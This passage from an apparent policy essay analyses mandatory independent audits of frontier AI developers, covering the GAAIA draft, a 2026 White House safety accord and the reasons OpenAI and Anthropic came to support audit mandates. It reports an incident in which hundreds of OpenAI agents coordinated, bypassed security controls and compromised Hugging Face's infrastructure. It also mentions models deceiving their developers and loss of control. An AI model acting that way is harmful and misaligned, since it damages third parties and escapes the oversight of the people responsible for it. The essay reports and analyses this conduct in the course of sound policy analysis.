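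A federal law would be more likely to impose equal burdens, but the official in charge would need some independence from the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Under the GAAIA draft, the head of that centre would license the auditors. A president could then help or punish a developer through its auditor, which would make the burdens unequal.

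Companies also need some protection against having to repeat the same audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires at least equivalent audits. This seems a good way to avoid duplication without lowering the standard. Congress could still pre-empt the Illinois law.

### The White House accord

The White House accord is a hard case because its six signatories have promised to do the same thing at the same time, but no law makes them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. At a meeting with the government's AI task force in early December, they agreed on these dates, which Stan took from a White House statement:

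| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

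The companies have set a deadline for hiring auditors but none for finishing the audits. A company that signed a contract on 30 December for a two-week review of a few documents would keep its promise as fully as one that hired a team for a year. The January deadline for boards is even weaker, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can miss the deadline without breaking its promise.

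Stan links to coverage reporting that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord. Both build large models and rent out computing power to other developers. All six signatories are American, so the accord also leaves out every Chinese and European developer. A company that didn't sign may still support oversight. In December, Microsoft published proposals that included government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own", as Newsweek reports.

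A joint promise is still better than six separate ones. Each company can check on 1 January whether its rivals have announced an auditor, and one that hasn't will have to explain itself to the press and the White House. But the promise is fragile if a company will hire a serious auditor only when all the others do. If each of the six independently has a 90% chance of hiring one, the chance that all six do is only about 53%.

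The government could enforce the promise without a law. It buys AI, controls exports and has already blacklisted one of the signatories, so a company has good reason not to embarrass it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described it as nonbinding in December. If enforcement depends on the government's goodwill, the government can also quietly excuse a company it likes. The accord therefore meets the condition of credible enforcement only as long as the White House cares about it, and it hardly meets the condition of equal depth.

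### Why OpenAI and Anthropic came to support mandatory audits

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. This was the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic had already gone further. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It also called for the government to be able to block a model's release.

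The most obvious explanation is the series of security incidents in 2026, above all the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, said that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated, bypassed security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. Until then, people had mostly discussed this kind of harm as a possibility, and it came from models that weren't even on sale.

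The attack also showed how little the existing laws required developers to report. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the attack or any other incident of the past year met California's threshold for reporting, and that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. Illinois's law treats a loss of control as reportable if it causes death or injury, so developers could be free not to report an attack that damages only computers. A separate clause on models that deceive their own developer might cover some attacks, but only those that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

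But the attack can't be the whole explanation, because both companies had begun to support such rules before it happened. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers approved before July. OpenAI had endorsed the matching state laws as the basis for a national standard before the governor signed SB 315, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. By June, OpenAI had also published a blueprint for federal rules that included outside audits. The attack probably made both companies' support more urgent and easier to defend. Kelley (2026) also reported, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that after the attack one of the bill's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models.

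Amodei gives a broader version of the same explanation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. He says this changed when the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". This account fits the order of events well, but it comes from the person whose motives are in question.

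A second explanation is that the companies want to bind their rivals. Anthropic already gives METR employee-like access, so a mandate would impose on its competitors a burden it has chosen to accept. A shared requirement is supposed to work this way, so the motive isn't discreditable. It would be more troubling if a company wrote the rule to match its own practices, for example by requiring whatever its preferred auditor already does.

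Anthropic's proposal would also restrict Anthropic, possibly before any other developer. Automated research is one of the four risks it covers, and METR has found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company that wanted only to hold back its rivals would probably not propose letting the government block a model over that risk. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a leading developer might accept some delay in exchange for rules that are harder for newcomers to meet.

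The third explanation, that companies support moderate rules to avoid stricter or more varied ones, fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI supported only parts of the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors want to replace differing state laws, and has called its approach to matching state laws "reverse federalism". If Bores is right, it has also opposed audit mandates in several states. This suggests that OpenAI can accept audits but wants one predictable set of rules.

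OpenAI's record also includes evidence against this explanation. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. A company that wanted only to escape state regulation would be unlikely to ask for more of it, unless it expected the rule anyway and hoped to shape it.

Growing evidence of danger seems the best explanation for Anthropic's position, though it also helped that a mandate would change its practices less than most of its rivals'. For OpenAI, a wish for uniform rules probably mattered more, and the attack on its record made opposing audits much harder. Both companies' responses to the ASSURE Act will help test these explanations. The act would apply in only one state, take the choice of evaluator away from the companies and let officials stop a training run, so a company that mainly wanted light or uniform rules would have good reason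 to oppose it.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Critics of mandates worry that audits will turn into box-ticking. A company forced to buy an audit it doesn't want may look for the cheapest one that satisfies the law, and Gujarat's factories did that for years. Illinois asks the auditor whether the developer has "substantially complied", a question a careless auditor could answer after reading little more than the company's policies.

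The best reply is to expose shallow work and attach consequences to it. Illinois at least requires auditors to publish their methods, subject to redactions, so that readers can see whether they examined anything beyond the paperwork. Companies also need to keep the right records as they work. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An auditor can't recover an explanation months later if nobody wrote it down. But neither measure stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, so the ASSURE Act's state-assigned evaluators are a more complete answer.

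Mandates can also protect large companies from new competitors. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. Even so, 0.2% is unlikely to keep anyone out of an industry where a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies below the threshold pay nothing.

A shortage of auditors is a more serious barrier. If the largest developers book every qualified team for the year, a newcomer may have to wait months for an audit. Registration rules like California's could reduce the supply of auditors further. Regulators could reserve some auditors' time for new entrants, or extend a newcomer's deadline if it can show that no registered auditor was available. Extensions need limits, because a developer that has just trained a dangerous model shouldn't be able to avoid scrutiny by failing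 to find an auditor.

The strongest objection to requiring audits immediately is that nobody has agreed on how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques OpenAI's blueprint and says that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. CDT adds that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. A law that requires auditors to follow "best practices", as Illinois's does, could make it very hard to replace whatever methods auditors use first.

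This is a good reason to limit what early audits claim, but not a reason to delay audits until the science of AI safety is finished. Auditors can already check whether a test took place, who approved a release and whether the product on sale has the filters the company described. They can also gain experience before the law requires audits, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave the public exposed. A reasonable compromise is to require the checks that auditors can do now and review the rest regularly. Illinois will have to publish a report by January 2029 and every year after that, and these reports can include recommended changes to the Act.

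Finally, a law can't equalise burdens between American and foreign developers if it doesn't reach the foreign ones. Illinois's law covers foreign developers, and the FRONTIER Act would cover companies in foreign commerce, so being based in China wouldn't exempt a company that sells to Americans. But these rules would be hard to enforce against a company with no offices or assets in the United States, which could publish its model for anyone to download and ignore the auditor and the fine.

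Foreign competition only partly weakens the case for requiring audits, because most of the companies that American developers compete with for American customers are also American. A federal law could remove the penalty for being audited among these companies, whatever China does. If a foreign rival is close behind, legislators can keep the requirement and have auditors do more of their work during training, so that audits delay releases less. A rule that also binds developers in China would need an agreement between governments and ways to verify compliance.
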